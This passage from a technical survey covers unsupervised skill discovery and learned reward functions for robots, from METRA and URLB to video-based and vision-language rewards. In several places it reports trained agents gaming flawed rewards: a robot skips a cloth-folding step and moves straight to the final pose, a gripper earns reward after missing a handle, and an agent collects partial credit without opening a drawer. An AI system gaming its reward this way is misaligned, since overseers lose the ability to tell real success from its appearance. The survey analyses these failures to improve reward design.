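Even perfect training would not guarantee coverage, as the four-room house showed. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, comparing two sets of four skills in a small maze. Each skill in the first set stays in its own square, while each skill in the second divides its time equally between two squares of its own, so the second set covers eight squares instead of four.

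| Skill set | H[S] | H[S\|Z] | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square each | ln 4 = 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Two squares each | ln 8 = 2.08 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 1.39 |

The second set visits twice as many squares for the same score. To break the tie, Le Tolguenec and colleagues' method, LEADS, steers each skill towards states that it can reach, that other skills are unlikely to reach, and that earlier policies rarely visited. They acknowledge that the resulting objective is no longer a bound on mutual information. LEADS explored better than earlier methods on mazes and simulated robots.

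The tie exists only because the number of skills is fixed at four. Eight skills with one square each would score ln 8, or 2.08, so with enough skills mutual information favours coverage. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyses this case, in which the agent may use any number of skills and choose how often to use each.

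They describe a policy by the share of its time it spends in each state. In a world with three states, each policy is a point in a triangle, and the achievable points form a flat-sided shape with corners. A reward gives each state a value, so the total reward rises steadily in one direction across the shape, and some corner always has the highest total. Conversely, each corner is the best policy for some reward.

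Skills that maximise mutual information always lie at corners, so each is the best possible policy for some task, but that task may be useless, such as lying on one's back. The skills also leave out most corners. Apart from special cases, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, while the number of corners can reach the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, that is at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. Allowing more skill codes only produces duplicate skills. Picking the best learned skill for a task will therefore often give a suboptimal policy.

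As a starting point for further training, the skills come out better. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine build on a standard result of information theory:

$$\max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)=\min_{\rho}\;\max_{z}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s\mid z)\,\big\|\,\rho(s)\big)$$

Here ρ(s|z) is the share of time that skill z spends in each state, and D_KL measures how far one such distribution is from another. Solving the right-hand side means finding the distribution ρ that makes the distance to the farthest skill as small as possible. The solution is the average over the skills. If one skill stays in room A and another in room B, an even average is ln 2, or 0.69, from both. An average that is 90% in room A would be 0.11 from the first skill but 2.30 from the second.

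They prove that an agent starting from this average does best against the least favourable task reward, counting both the reward it misses and a penalty for moving away from the start. But the proof assumes that the agent can directly and exactly change the share of time it spends in each state. A real agent has to change its network's weights and collect data to see the effect. The guarantee also covers rewards that nobody would choose, so a designer who expects mostly walking tasks could probably find a better starting point.

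### The Unsupervised RL Benchmark

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*) to measure how well trained agents adapt to new tasks in practice. It has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged walker must stand, walk, flip or run, a four-legged robot must stand, walk, jump or run, and a robot arm must reach four different positions. An agent first practises for up to 2 million steps without a task reward, then gets 100,000 steps with one. A score of 100% means matching an agent that trained on the task reward for 2 million steps.

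Earlier comparisons had varied the learning algorithm along with the reward, so Laskin and colleagues rebuilt eight methods on the same algorithm and changed only the reward used during practice.

| Kind of method | What earns reward during practice | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | States that the agent cannot predict well | ICM, Disagreement, RND |
| Data-based | States far from those already visited | APT, ProtoRL |
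| Competence-based | Distinguishable skills, in two methods combined with exploration | DIAYN, APS, SMM |

No method solved the benchmark, and the best scored between 40% and 70%. When agents received the simulator's description of the state, starting from random weights was about as good as most kinds of practice. When they received camera images, most methods lost 20% to 50%, with the largest losses on the four-legged robot and the arm. Random starting weights also did worse with images, so practice helped more there, probably because it taught the network to interpret the images.

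The competence-based methods trailed the other two kinds overall, and none had the best average score on any task. Longer practice did not reliably help either, since scores stayed level or fell in 9 of 18 comparisons.

These results are evidence, though not conclusive, against using the skills as a starting point. Laskin and colleagues fine-tuned every method in the same simple way and suggest that methods with a skill code may need a different procedure. The low scores from images also partly reflect the methods available in 2021. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal results with an agent that learns a model of its environment, but notes that the benchmark makes this easier by keeping the environment almost identical between practice and task.

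In 2022, Laskin and other researchers introduced Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC). They argued that the discriminators in earlier methods could handle only small sets of skills, and that those methods did too little to make behaviour diverse. CIC uses skill codes of 64 numbers and learns an embedding that matches each change of state to the code the agent was following. It rewards the agent for changes whose embeddings lie far from their nearest neighbours. On the benchmark's tasks with state descriptions, CIC adapted better than both the earlier skill methods and the leading exploration methods.

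### Rewarding distance travelled

Park, Choi and colleagues made a different change, which removes the ceiling on the reward. They start from VIC, which infers the skill from where an attempt ends, and let the discriminator's estimate be the movement Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) in an embedding φ. Expanding the square gives

$$-\tfrac12\lVert z-\Delta\rVert^2=\Delta^{\!\top}z-\tfrac12\lVert\Delta\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$$

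The last term doesn't depend on what the agent does. The first is large when the agent moves in direction z, and the second penalises long movements. If z has length 1 and the agent moves exactly in its direction, a movement of length 1 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on these two terms, while a movement of length 10 scores 10 − 50 = −40. The objective therefore rewards the agent for moving in the right direction but not for going far.

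Their method, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery or LSD, drops the penalty and keeps only Δᵀz. On its own, this would be easy to exploit, because the embedding could inflate all its numbers while the agent stood still. LSD therefore requires that no two states lie further apart in the embedding than they really are:

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert\le\lVert x-y\rVert$$

A movement of length 10 in the embedding now needs a change of at least 10 in the state.

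When skills come from a numbered list, the agent can also earn reward without learning different behaviours. With four skills, the usual code for the first is (1, 0, 0, 0), for the second (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. If every skill runs the same ten metres and the embedding records this as (10, 0, 0, 0), the first skill earns 10 and the others earn nothing, for an average of 2.5. LSD replaces the zeros in the codes with −1/3, so the other three skills lose 3.33 each and the average falls to 0.

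Park and colleagues counted how many one-by-one squares of floor the skills visited in 200 attempts on the ant and a simulated humanoid. LSD covered more squares than every earlier method they tested, including versions whose discriminators saw only the robot's position. With 16 numbered skills, the ant learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips. With continuous codes it mainly learned to travel, because the reward depends on how far it goes in each direction.

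LSD measures distance by adding up differences between the numbers that describe each state, so the units matter. A metre of travel and a radian of knee bend both count as a change of 1. The researchers rescaled the numbers to compensate, but acknowledge that the skills still depend on which parts of the rescaled state space extend furthest. The reason for using this distance no longer holds with camera images, because the method would have to compare them pixel by pixel.

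### Distance measured in time steps

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaced this distance with the *temporal distance*, the smallest number of time steps an agent needs to get from one state to the other. The temporal distance depends on what the agent can do, not on how a camera or simulator describes the state, so it applies equally to images.

In theory, METRA replaces mutual information with the Wasserstein dependency measure. Both compare how skills and states actually occur together with how they would occur if they were unrelated. Mutual information registers only whether the two differ, while the Wasserstein measure also counts how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other. After several simplifications, Park and colleagues arrive at a reward of the same form as LSD's:

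$$r=\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\!\top}z\qquad\text{with}\qquad\lVert\phi(s')-\phi(s)\rVert\le1$$

for every pair of states one time step apart. If two skills end d steps to the left and d steps to the right of the start, their mutual information is 0.69 for any d. With z set to −1 and 1 and an embedding that records position, METRA's objective averages d, which is 1 for neighbouring places and 100 for distant ones.

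In two dimensions, take the skill z = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. One time step can earn the following rewards.

| Movement in the embedding | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), straight along z | 0.36 + 0.64 | 1 |
| (1, 0), partly along z | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to z | 0.48 − 0.48 | 0 |
| (−0.6, −0.8), straight back | −0.36 − 0.64 | −1 |

A robot that keeps moving along z for 100 steps earns a total reward of 100, but one that swings a leg out and back earns nothing overall because the rewards for the two movements cancel. Rewards cancel in the same way in the safe form of partial credit for opening a door.

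The embedding and the policy are trained together to increase the same reward. Suppose the robot needs at most 10 steps to change from any leg pose to any other, but 200 steps to cross the room. Because the embedding can change by at most 1 per step, two poses can be at most 10 apart in it, while opposite walls can be up to 200 apart. The embedding has only two dimensions, so the reward increases most when they represent position. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which it varies most.

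The agent can also use the embedding to reach a goal without further training. It embeds its current state and the goal, and uses the direction from the state to the goal as its skill. On five goal-reaching tasks, METRA did better this way than LEXA, a leading method that trains a separate policy for reaching goals.

### Walking learned from camera images

The main test used a four-legged robot, Quadruped, and a two-legged one, Humanoid, both seen through colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, although not all of them ran in every environment. In both environments, only METRA learned to travel in different directions from images. LSD failed, as its inventors had expected. CIC, which had done well on the benchmark, failed to explore large parts of the environments. Pure exploration methods mostly produced chaotic movement, because a robot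 can try endless combinations of joint angles without leaving the spot.

These results use eight random seeds and are strong evidence that METRA's agents travel, though two of the researchers' choices helped. They coloured the floor because images of a plain one would not show how far the robot had gone. Outside the tests on tasks, they also scored the walking robots by how much floor they covered, which is close to what METRA maximises. When a second policy used the frozen skills to solve five tasks, METRA was best or nearly best, but most of these tasks also depended on reaching a place.

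Temporal distance makes slow changes count for more than quick ones, whatever their value to people. If a noisy television can show any picture after any other in one step, all its pictures must lie within distance 1 of each other, so watching it rightly earns little reward. But a robot can also knock over a vase in one step, which it can never undo. The embedding must place the states before and after at most 1 apart, so the breakage counts for no more than one step of walking. The underlying limitation, which Park and colleagues acknowledge, is that an ordinary distance is the same in both directions while the number of steps may not be. They suggest using a one-way distance in environments where this matters.

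### Mutual information with a term removed

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that METRA's success does not require the Wasserstein measure. They point out that METRA's training doesn't enforce its limit on the length of every step, because it uses one penalty weight for all pairs of states, which only keeps the average squared length at 1. On the ant, the average over 10,000 steps was 0.988, with individual steps spread on both sides of 1. If 99 steps in a hundred have a squared length of 0.9, the remaining one can have 10.9, or a length of 3.3. A rare event such as breaking the vase could therefore count for more than METRA's theory allows.

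They then compare METRA's objective with a known lower bound on the mutual information between skills and changes of state. With Δ now standing for the movement φ(s′) − φ(s) in one step, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{\!\top}z\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\mathbb{E}_{z'}\,e^{\Delta^{\!\top}z'}\Big]$$

where z′ is a skill drawn at random. The first term is METRA's reward. The second grows as movements get longer, and METRA's average limit on length approximates it while the embedding trains. When the policy trains, METRA uses only the first term.

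To see the effect of leaving out the second term, suppose there are two skills, z = 1 and z = −1, and each moves a distance L in its own direction.

| L | First term (METRA's reward) | Second term | Bound on mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.31 | 0.69 |

The bound levels off at ln 2, the maximum mutual information for two skills, but the first term keeps growing. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe the policy's objective as mutual information plus an exploration bonus.

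Their experiments support this reading. On the ant, METRA covered as much ground when they trained its embedding with the mutual-information bound. They also built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which performed roughly on par with METRA across six environments, with ten random seeds each. But when they put the second term back into CSF's reward, so that the policy maximised mutual information alone, CSF failed to discover skills.

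So the two groups disagree less than their papers suggest. Mutual information can explain how METRA learns its embedding, but both groups find that a policy needs an additional incentive to travel. CSF, like METRA, scores a skill by the difference between two embedded states, and its performance collapsed with every other form of embedding that Zheng and colleagues tried.

### Later changes to what counts

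By 2026, METRA had become a common starting point. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) keeps METRA's objective for the embedding and aims to reduce the amount of practice needed, a weakness the METRA paper had pointed out. As *COLLIE* (2026) notes, methods in this family accept any distance function, so a designer can also change which differences between states count.

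*Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds the robot's symmetry into its skills. The ant robot looks the same after a quarter turn, so running north and running east can be versions of one behaviour that the agent needn't learn twice. For Quadruped, the symmetry is a mirror image. The method covered more ground than METRA, with less practice, on the ant and the image-based Quadruped. The ant result comes from four random seeds, and the designer has to know the robot's symmetries beforehand. Coverage is again the number of floor squares visited, so the comparison doesn't show whether the skills are more varied in other ways.

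*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) observes that METRA's reward for distance also favours moving through the states as fast as possible, which may be undesirable in a robot. The paper's alternative reward matches the length of each movement to the length of the skill code, so that a short code can stand for a slow movement. Training starts with the original reward, which is more stable early on, and gradually shifts to the new one.

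*UpSkill* (2026) applies mutual information to language models, where each code should lead to a recognisably different way of answering. This can help when a model gets several attempts at a problem and only one has to be right. Alongside this diversity objective, the model trains on a reward for answers that a program can check.

Some work on agile robots also no longer relies on diversity alone. SDAX, which Rho and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines skill discovery with explicit task rewards to teach robots to leap, climb and cross obstacles. Diversity helps the robot explore and find a movement that earns the task reward. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) draws a general conclusion from SDAX and four other methods that use mutual information: some other source of guidance determines which behaviours emerge, and mutual information only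 determines which code stands for which behaviour. In SDAX that guidance is the task reward, which someone still has to specify.

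## Rewards from the order of frames in large video collections, 2018–2026

Video of people doing everyday tasks is plentiful, and researchers can learn a reward from it without a separate record of the people's actions. From 2018, many did so by assuming that later frames are closer to the goal in a recording that ends in success.

A 2018 method learned rewards for video games from YouTube recordings. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues point out in *XIRL* (2021) that the method required the expert and the learner to have the same body in the same setting.

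### Aligning videos of different bodies

Zakka and colleagues wanted a reward that also works for bodies that don't appear in the videos. A human hand may scoop up five pens at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. A reward that compares the robot with the video at the same elapsed time, as the time-contrastive pouring reward did, would then compare different stages of the task.

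Their method, XIRL, trains an embedding by *temporal cycle-consistency*. It starts from frame t of video A, finds the matching stage in video B, and then searches for the way back. If a_t is the embedding of the starting frame and b_k is the embedding of frame k in B, the match is a weighted average:

$$\tilde b=\sum_k\alpha_k b_k\qquad\text{with}\qquad\alpha_k=\frac{e^{-\lVert a_t-b_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert a_t-b_j\rVert^2}}$$

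The weight α_k is largest for the frames of B that most resemble the starting frame. The same calculation in reverse gives each frame k of A a weight β_k for its similarity to the match. The average landing point is μ, and the loss is its squared distance from the start:

$$L=(\mu-t)^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad\mu=\sum_k k\,\beta_k$$

Suppose frames 2 and 10 of a pouring video both show an upright bottle and have the same embedding. When the cycle starts at frame 2, the return step puts half the weight on each frame, so μ is 6 and the loss is 16. To reduce the loss, the embedding must encode a difference between the two frames, such as the level in the glass.

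The reward is then the negative squared distance to the goal:

$$r(s)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\lVert\phi(s)-g\rVert^2$$

Here φ(s) is the embedding of the current image, g is the average embedding of the last frames of all the videos, and κ sets the scale.

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on a simulated task, seen from above, in which an agent sweeps three blocks into a zone. The agent's body was either a gripper or one of three sticks of different lengths, and they recorded 1,000 successful demonstrations with each of the four bodies. The gripper's demonstrations were on average more than twice as long as the longest stick's. For each body, they learned a reward from videos of the other three and trained a policy on it, with five random seeds. Policies learned faster with XIRL's reward than with the other learned rewards, including a single-camera time-contrastive reward and one based on a classifier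 of final frames. They also learned at least as fast as with the true reward, which counts only the blocks in the zone.

The result is good evidence that the reward carries over to a new body. However, the policies received the exact positions of the blocks, and only the reward used images. Zakka and colleagues had not yet trained a real robot.

XIRL also gives partial reward to failed attempts. In recordings of people moving pens into one cup and then another, leaving the pens in the first cup earned about half as much reward as finishing, which seems right. In a drawer task, an arm that hit the drawer without opening it still earned some reward for approaching it. Partial reward helps a policy early in training, but the policy can also collect it without opening the drawer.

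*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) uses the same form of reward. g averages the last frames of all the videos, so it represents success only if the videos end in success. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies collections in which some demonstrations may not end in success.

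### Distance to a goal image as a value

XIRL needs videos of the task itself. *VIP* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) trained a single embedding on general video and used it unchanged for robots and tasks absent from its training data. The training video consisted of about 72,000 clips, or 4.3 million frames, from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings of daily activities.

A *value function* gives the return that an agent can expect from a given state. VIP assumes a reward of −1 for every frame before the goal, so the value of a frame is minus the discounted number of frames left before the goal. Learning which actions reach the goal would require action records, so Ma and colleagues replace this problem with a mathematically equivalent one about values that does not involve actions.

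They set the value equal to minus the distance d(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ between the embeddings of a frame o and the goal image g. For a clip that starts at o₀ and ends at g, the loss is

$$L=(1-\gamma)\,d(o_0)+\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,1+\gamma d(o')-d(o)}\big]$$

Here o and o′ are consecutive frames, the average runs over sampled pairs, γ is the discount factor, 0.98, and the 1 is the penalty for each step. The second term is small when each frame is clearly farther from the goal than the next. The first term pulls the clip's first and last frames together, which stops all the distances from growing. In the ideal solution, d(o) = 1 + γd(o′), so a frame one step before the goal has distance 1, ten steps before it 9.1, and fifty steps before it 31.8.

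The paper's final formula reverses the signs of d(o) and d(o′), which would make distances grow as the goal gets closer. The paper's derivation and sample code both give the version above.

The reward for each step is the reduction in distance:

$$R=d(o_t)-d(o_{t+1})$$

For a robot opening a door, it might look like this:

| What the camera shows | Distance to goal image | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper far from the handle | 10 | – |
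| Gripper on the handle | 7 | 3 |
| No change | 7 | 0 |
| Gripper slips off | 8 | −1 |
| Door half open | 3 | 5 |
| Door open | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The rewards add up to 9.5, the first distance minus the last, so detours cancel out as they do in METRA. The formula therefore handles undone steps correctly, provided the embedding distance rises when a step comes undone.

A planner using VIP's reward solved about 30% of 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, tested with three camera positions and three random seeds. With more candidate movements to choose from, it solved 44%, while planners using other embeddings often got worse. When Ma and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning with a reward given only for success, the agents solved none of the tasks.

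A real robot arm also learned four tasks from about 20 demonstrations each. The training weighted each step by the exponential of its reward, whereas plain imitation weights all steps equally. The figures are success rates over ten trials. R3M is an earlier embedding trained on the same video collection with text descriptions.

| Task | VIP, plain imitation | VIP, weighted by reward | R3M, weighted by reward |
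|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% |

Ten trials is a small sample, but the gains on the melon and towel are large. The test was easy, though, because the reward was only used to pick out the important steps in recordings, and the policy never searched for new ways to score highly. Even on the recorded robot videos, VIP's distance to the goal increased on 24% of steps, compared with 32% for R3M.

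Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a single goal image can't express some tasks, such as those with required intermediate steps. The distance is also the same in both directions, as in METRA, although opening a jar may be easier than closing it.

### Rewarding what a video model expects

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, use the order of frames without measuring distance to the end. Their method, VIPER, trains a model on expert videos to predict the next frame, then rewards an agent when its own next frame is one the model finds likely:

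$$r_t=\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-k},\dots,x_t)+\beta\,r_t^{\text{expl}}$$

Here x_t is the image at step t, k sets how far back the model's input goes, and p is the probability the model assigns to the next image. The last term is an exploration bonus with weight β.

The bonus is needed because the most likely behaviour can be unlike anything in the videos. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, the most likely sequence is all heads, with a log-probability of −511. A typical sequence, with 600 heads and 400 tails, has a lower log-probability of −673. An agent rewarded only for likelihood would produce all heads, which nobody would see in practice. The bonus encourages varied behaviour, so that the agent's videos as a whole resemble the experts', and without it the agents' behaviour collapsed.

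Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 simulated tasks using only camera images. It performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward and exact state on 15 control tasks, and nearly as well as agents trained on the game score on seven Atari games. On six robot-arm tasks, it outperformed agents trained on the true reward, which came only after long sequences of correct actions. But the expert videos for the control tasks and games came from agents that had already trained on the true reward. The experiments therefore show that good videos can replace a reward, but they don't show that such videos are easy to find.

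In one generalisation test, the researchers trained the model on videos of two robot arms doing partly different tasks. The model then supplied a usable reward for one arm on a task it had seen only the other arm perform.

Behaviour that is likely under the model may not be successful. The robot arm accelerated slowly in the demonstrations, so neighbouring frames were almost identical and the model assigned a high likelihood to standing still. Policies trained on this reward rarely moved. Escontrela and colleagues fixed this by using every fourth frame, which increases the movement between frames.

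In Pong, the expert never conceded a point, so every training video showed the opponent's score as zero. Once the opponent scored, the picture was unfamiliar and the agent became erratic. Hiding the scoreboard made its play more stable. An agent may also prefer places where the next image is easy to predict, regardless of the task. This is the opposite of the noisy TV problem, because a blank wall would give the agent more reward than the television.

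### When later is not closer

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) criticises frame counts because people hesitate and break off one task to do another. If someone reaches a door handle 20 frames before the door is open, the ideal distance under VIP's discount factor is 16.6. If they stop at the handle for 50 frames to answer a question before opening the door, the distance when they reach the handle is 37.8, even though their hand is in the same position. The pause wrongly lowers the value of every frame before it.

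Retries cause a more serious error. If a person drops a cup, picks it up again and puts it on a shelf, the frames of the cup on the floor come after the first frames of it in the hand, so the drop counts as progress under time-based labels. Averaging over many videos helps if drops are rare, but a robot that is still learning drops things often.

Tasks that return to an earlier scene are also difficult, because a model that judges one image at a time has to give matching images the same score. For example, the cloth may lie in the same place before and after wiping a table, and if the crumbs don't show up on camera, the two images match. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe progress as dependent on the history of the attempt and not directly visible in a frame.

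All these errors are harder to correct when a collection contains only successes. In successful videos, the hand's usual movements, the passage of time and the change in the object occur together, so a model can predict the order of the frames from any of the three. Adding more successful videos doesn't separate them. That takes a failed attempt, in which the hand completes its movements and time passes but the door stays shut.

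*Rank2Reward* (2024) adds the robot's own experience to address part of the problem. Its reward is

$$\hat r(s)=\ln p_{\text{RF}}(s)+\alpha\big(\ln D(s)-\ln(1-D(s))\big)$$

The first term comes from a model trained to rank the frames of expert videos, and it is higher for frames that look further along in the task. D is a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image comes from an expert rather than the current policy, and α is a weight. With α = 1, a strange image that gets 0.9 from the ranking model but only 0.1 from the classifier has a reward of −2.30, compared with −0.69 for an image that gets 0.5 from both. As in VICE, however, the classifier can only correct a false success that looks different from a real one.

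### Rewarding the movement of objects

Verghese and Atkeson replace the distance to the end with a prediction of the next movement. Their model learns from human videos of a task how points on the relevant objects move from one frame to the next. The robot's reward measures whether the same points move in the predicted direction:

$$r_t=\sum_i\max\big(0,\cos\theta_i\big)$$

Here θ_i is the angle between the predicted and observed movements of point i. A point that moves exactly as predicted adds 1, and one that moves sideways or backwards adds nothing. A pause in a training video now affects the reward only at that moment, not at every earlier frame.

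They compared this reward with VIP on a real arm. Each policy started from ten demonstrations and practised for 100 attempts, or about an hour. The figures are average success rates over three runs, with 20 trials each.

| Task | Before practice | VIP | Motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

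Practising with VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one microwave attempt, the gripper missed the handle but still pulled back as if opening the door, and VIP's reward was positive. In one run with the cloth, the robot learned to skip the first corner and move its gripper straight to where a successful fold would end. One would expect these false positives from a model that has learned the usual sequence of movements along with the result. The motion reward was zero when the gripper missed the handle, because the microwave hadn't moved.

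The comparison gives the new method some advantage, because Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate motion model for each task, while VIP is a general model that receives only a goal image. Results also varied widely between runs, and in a simulated cabinet task the two rewards did equally well.

The motion reward may also have faults. Moving an object backwards earns zero rather than a penalty, so an agent that closes a door and opens it again may earn the reward a second time. Under VIP, which rewards differences in distance, the closing and reopening would cancel. The motion model also receives the fraction of the attempt that has elapsed, so it still depends partly on time.

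### Progress that can fall

A common score measures how well predicted progress agrees with the order of the frames, so a model that merely counts frames can score highly if the test videos contain only successes. Suppose five frames have true progress of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, because the robot drops something after the second frame. A perfect prediction has a rank correlation of only 0.5 with time, while a frame counter has a correlation of 1.

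In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built ReSTEP, a benchmark that avoids this fault. Its 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours in total, show a robot handling parcels or medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake and recovers. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong.

From these marks, Wang and colleagues construct a progress target that falls during a mistake. The fall per frame is

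$$\min\Big(\alpha,\frac{v}{L}\Big)$$

where α is the previous rate of progress, v is the progress when the mistake begins and L is its length in frames. If a robot has reached 0.4 at 0.01 per frame and then makes a 20-frame mistake, the target falls to 0.2. Labels based on time would have risen to 0.6. The rate of the fall is a convention, since nobody measured how much work the mistake undid.

The paper's model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier images. On parcels, its average error was 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a version that saw only the last four frames. Spreading those four frames over a longer period reduced that version's error to 1.14, so most of the benefit came from seeing further back. On bottles, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contain mistakes, REMORA's error was 3.3 points, compared with 3.5 for SARM, an earlier progress model. Both had trained on targets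 that fall during mistakes, and SARM ranked the frames slightly better. The parcel test is weak evidence about recovery because only one of its 196 recordings contains a mistake. Every recording in ReSTEP ends in success, so it doesn't test whether a model recognises an attempt that fails for good.

In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) train on failed attempts as well as successful ones. Earlier researchers had imitated setbacks by playing successful videos backwards, but this can't produce a failure that the originals never showed. Nie and colleagues keep time-based labels for smooth successes. For other recordings, annotators mark where progress stalls, falls or recovers. When a cup is dropped, for example, it is easier to judge that progress has fallen than to say how much remains.

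For a setback followed by a recovery, the loss on a frame during the setback is

$$\ell=\max\big(0,\;p-\min(p_{\text{before}},p_{\text{after}})+m\big)^2$$

Here p is the predicted progress, m is a required margin, and the other two values are the predictions before the setback and after the recovery. If those predictions are 0.60 and 0.62 and the margin is 0.1, a prediction of 0.7 for the dropped cup gets a penalty of 0.04, and any prediction up to 0.5 gets no penalty.

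On four simulated tasks, policies trained with time labels alone succeeded 19.6% of the time on average over the course of training. Adding the comparisons raised this to 36.7%, while adding judgements about which whole attempt was better left it at 19.4%. The comparisons were not enough on their own, because a model trained further on them alone gave almost the same near-zero score to every frame. On unseen recordings with unrecovered setbacks, the model trained with both time labels and comparisons satisfied 54% of the required comparisons, up from 42% with time labels alone.

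On 40 simulated tasks, the full method raised the average success rate to 62.5%, from 44.4% with a reward for task success alone. On three real insertion tasks, it reached 60.0% after 30 minutes of practice, compared with 23.3% for the success reward alone and 37.8% for Robometer, another learned reward model. A person took about a minute to mark the five imperfect recordings for each real task.

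Nie and colleagues also use the progress estimate more cautiously than XIRL or VIP, adding its discounted change to a separate reward for completing the task. This is the safe form of partial credit from 1999, so in principle a wrong estimate can slow learning but can't make failure more rewarding than success. This protection requires a reliable signal of success, which the order of frames in a video doesn't provide.

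## Vision-language models as reward functions, 2022–2026

The order of video frames doesn't show which task a person wants done, and each new task needs its own goal image. From 2022, researchers increasingly described the task in a sentence instead and used a vision-language model (VLM) trained on internet data to check whether the camera's images matched the description.

An early example is MineCLIP, a model for the video game Minecraft. As *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) explains, MineCLIP's developers adapted a general image-text model to a large collection of gameplay videos. An agent's reward depended on how well its view matched a description such as "collect wood". Adapting a large model to each new domain takes a lot of computation, so other researchers tried using general models unchanged.

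### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

CLIP, a model from 2021, contains two networks. One turns an image into an embedding and the other turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training on captioned images pulls each picture towards its own caption and away from other captions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the similarity between the two embeddings directly as a reward:

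$$R=\frac{g\cdot s}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

Here g is the embedding of the task description and s is the embedding of the current image. The reward is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

This score depends on the whole picture, including the floor and the lighting. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the adjusted reward is

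$$R=1-\tfrac12\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s)+(1-\alpha)\,s-g\big\rVert^2$$

where L is the line through the two sentences' embeddings and proj_L(s) is the point on it nearest to the image. When α is 0, the formula reduces to the plain similarity. When α is 1, only the image's position along the line counts, so anything unrelated to the difference between the two sentences drops out.

Suppose each embedding has three numbers, which represent what all pictures of the robot share, how far the robot is kneeling, and the lighting. The baseline is (0.8, −0.6, 0) and the goal is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

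| Image | Embedding | Reward with α = 0 | Reward with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half kneeling, normal light | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Kneeling, odd light | (0.53, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Plain similarity is slightly higher for the robot that is only half kneeling, and the adjustment corrects this. But the line may also leave out something relevant, and most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1.

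The main test used a simulated humanoid and eight poses, each described in one sentence. The humanoid succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. One of the researchers judged the attempts, counting an attempt as a success if the pose was right at least half the time. The figures come from the training run with the highest CLIP reward out of four, so a typical run may have done worse.

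The humanoid learned these poses only when the reward came from the largest CLIP model then publicly available. Realistic images also helped. On the mountain car task, training failed with the standard line drawing but succeeded once the researchers added textures to the car and the mountain, probably because the textured version looked more like CLIP's training images. Poses suit this kind of reward because a single image shows whether the robot has succeeded.

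### Comparisons, percentages and the word "True"

Newer VLMs can compare several images and answer questions about them, which gives researchers other ways to obtain a reward. They can ask the model directly for a score between 0 and 1, but these scores tend to be noisy and inconsistent.

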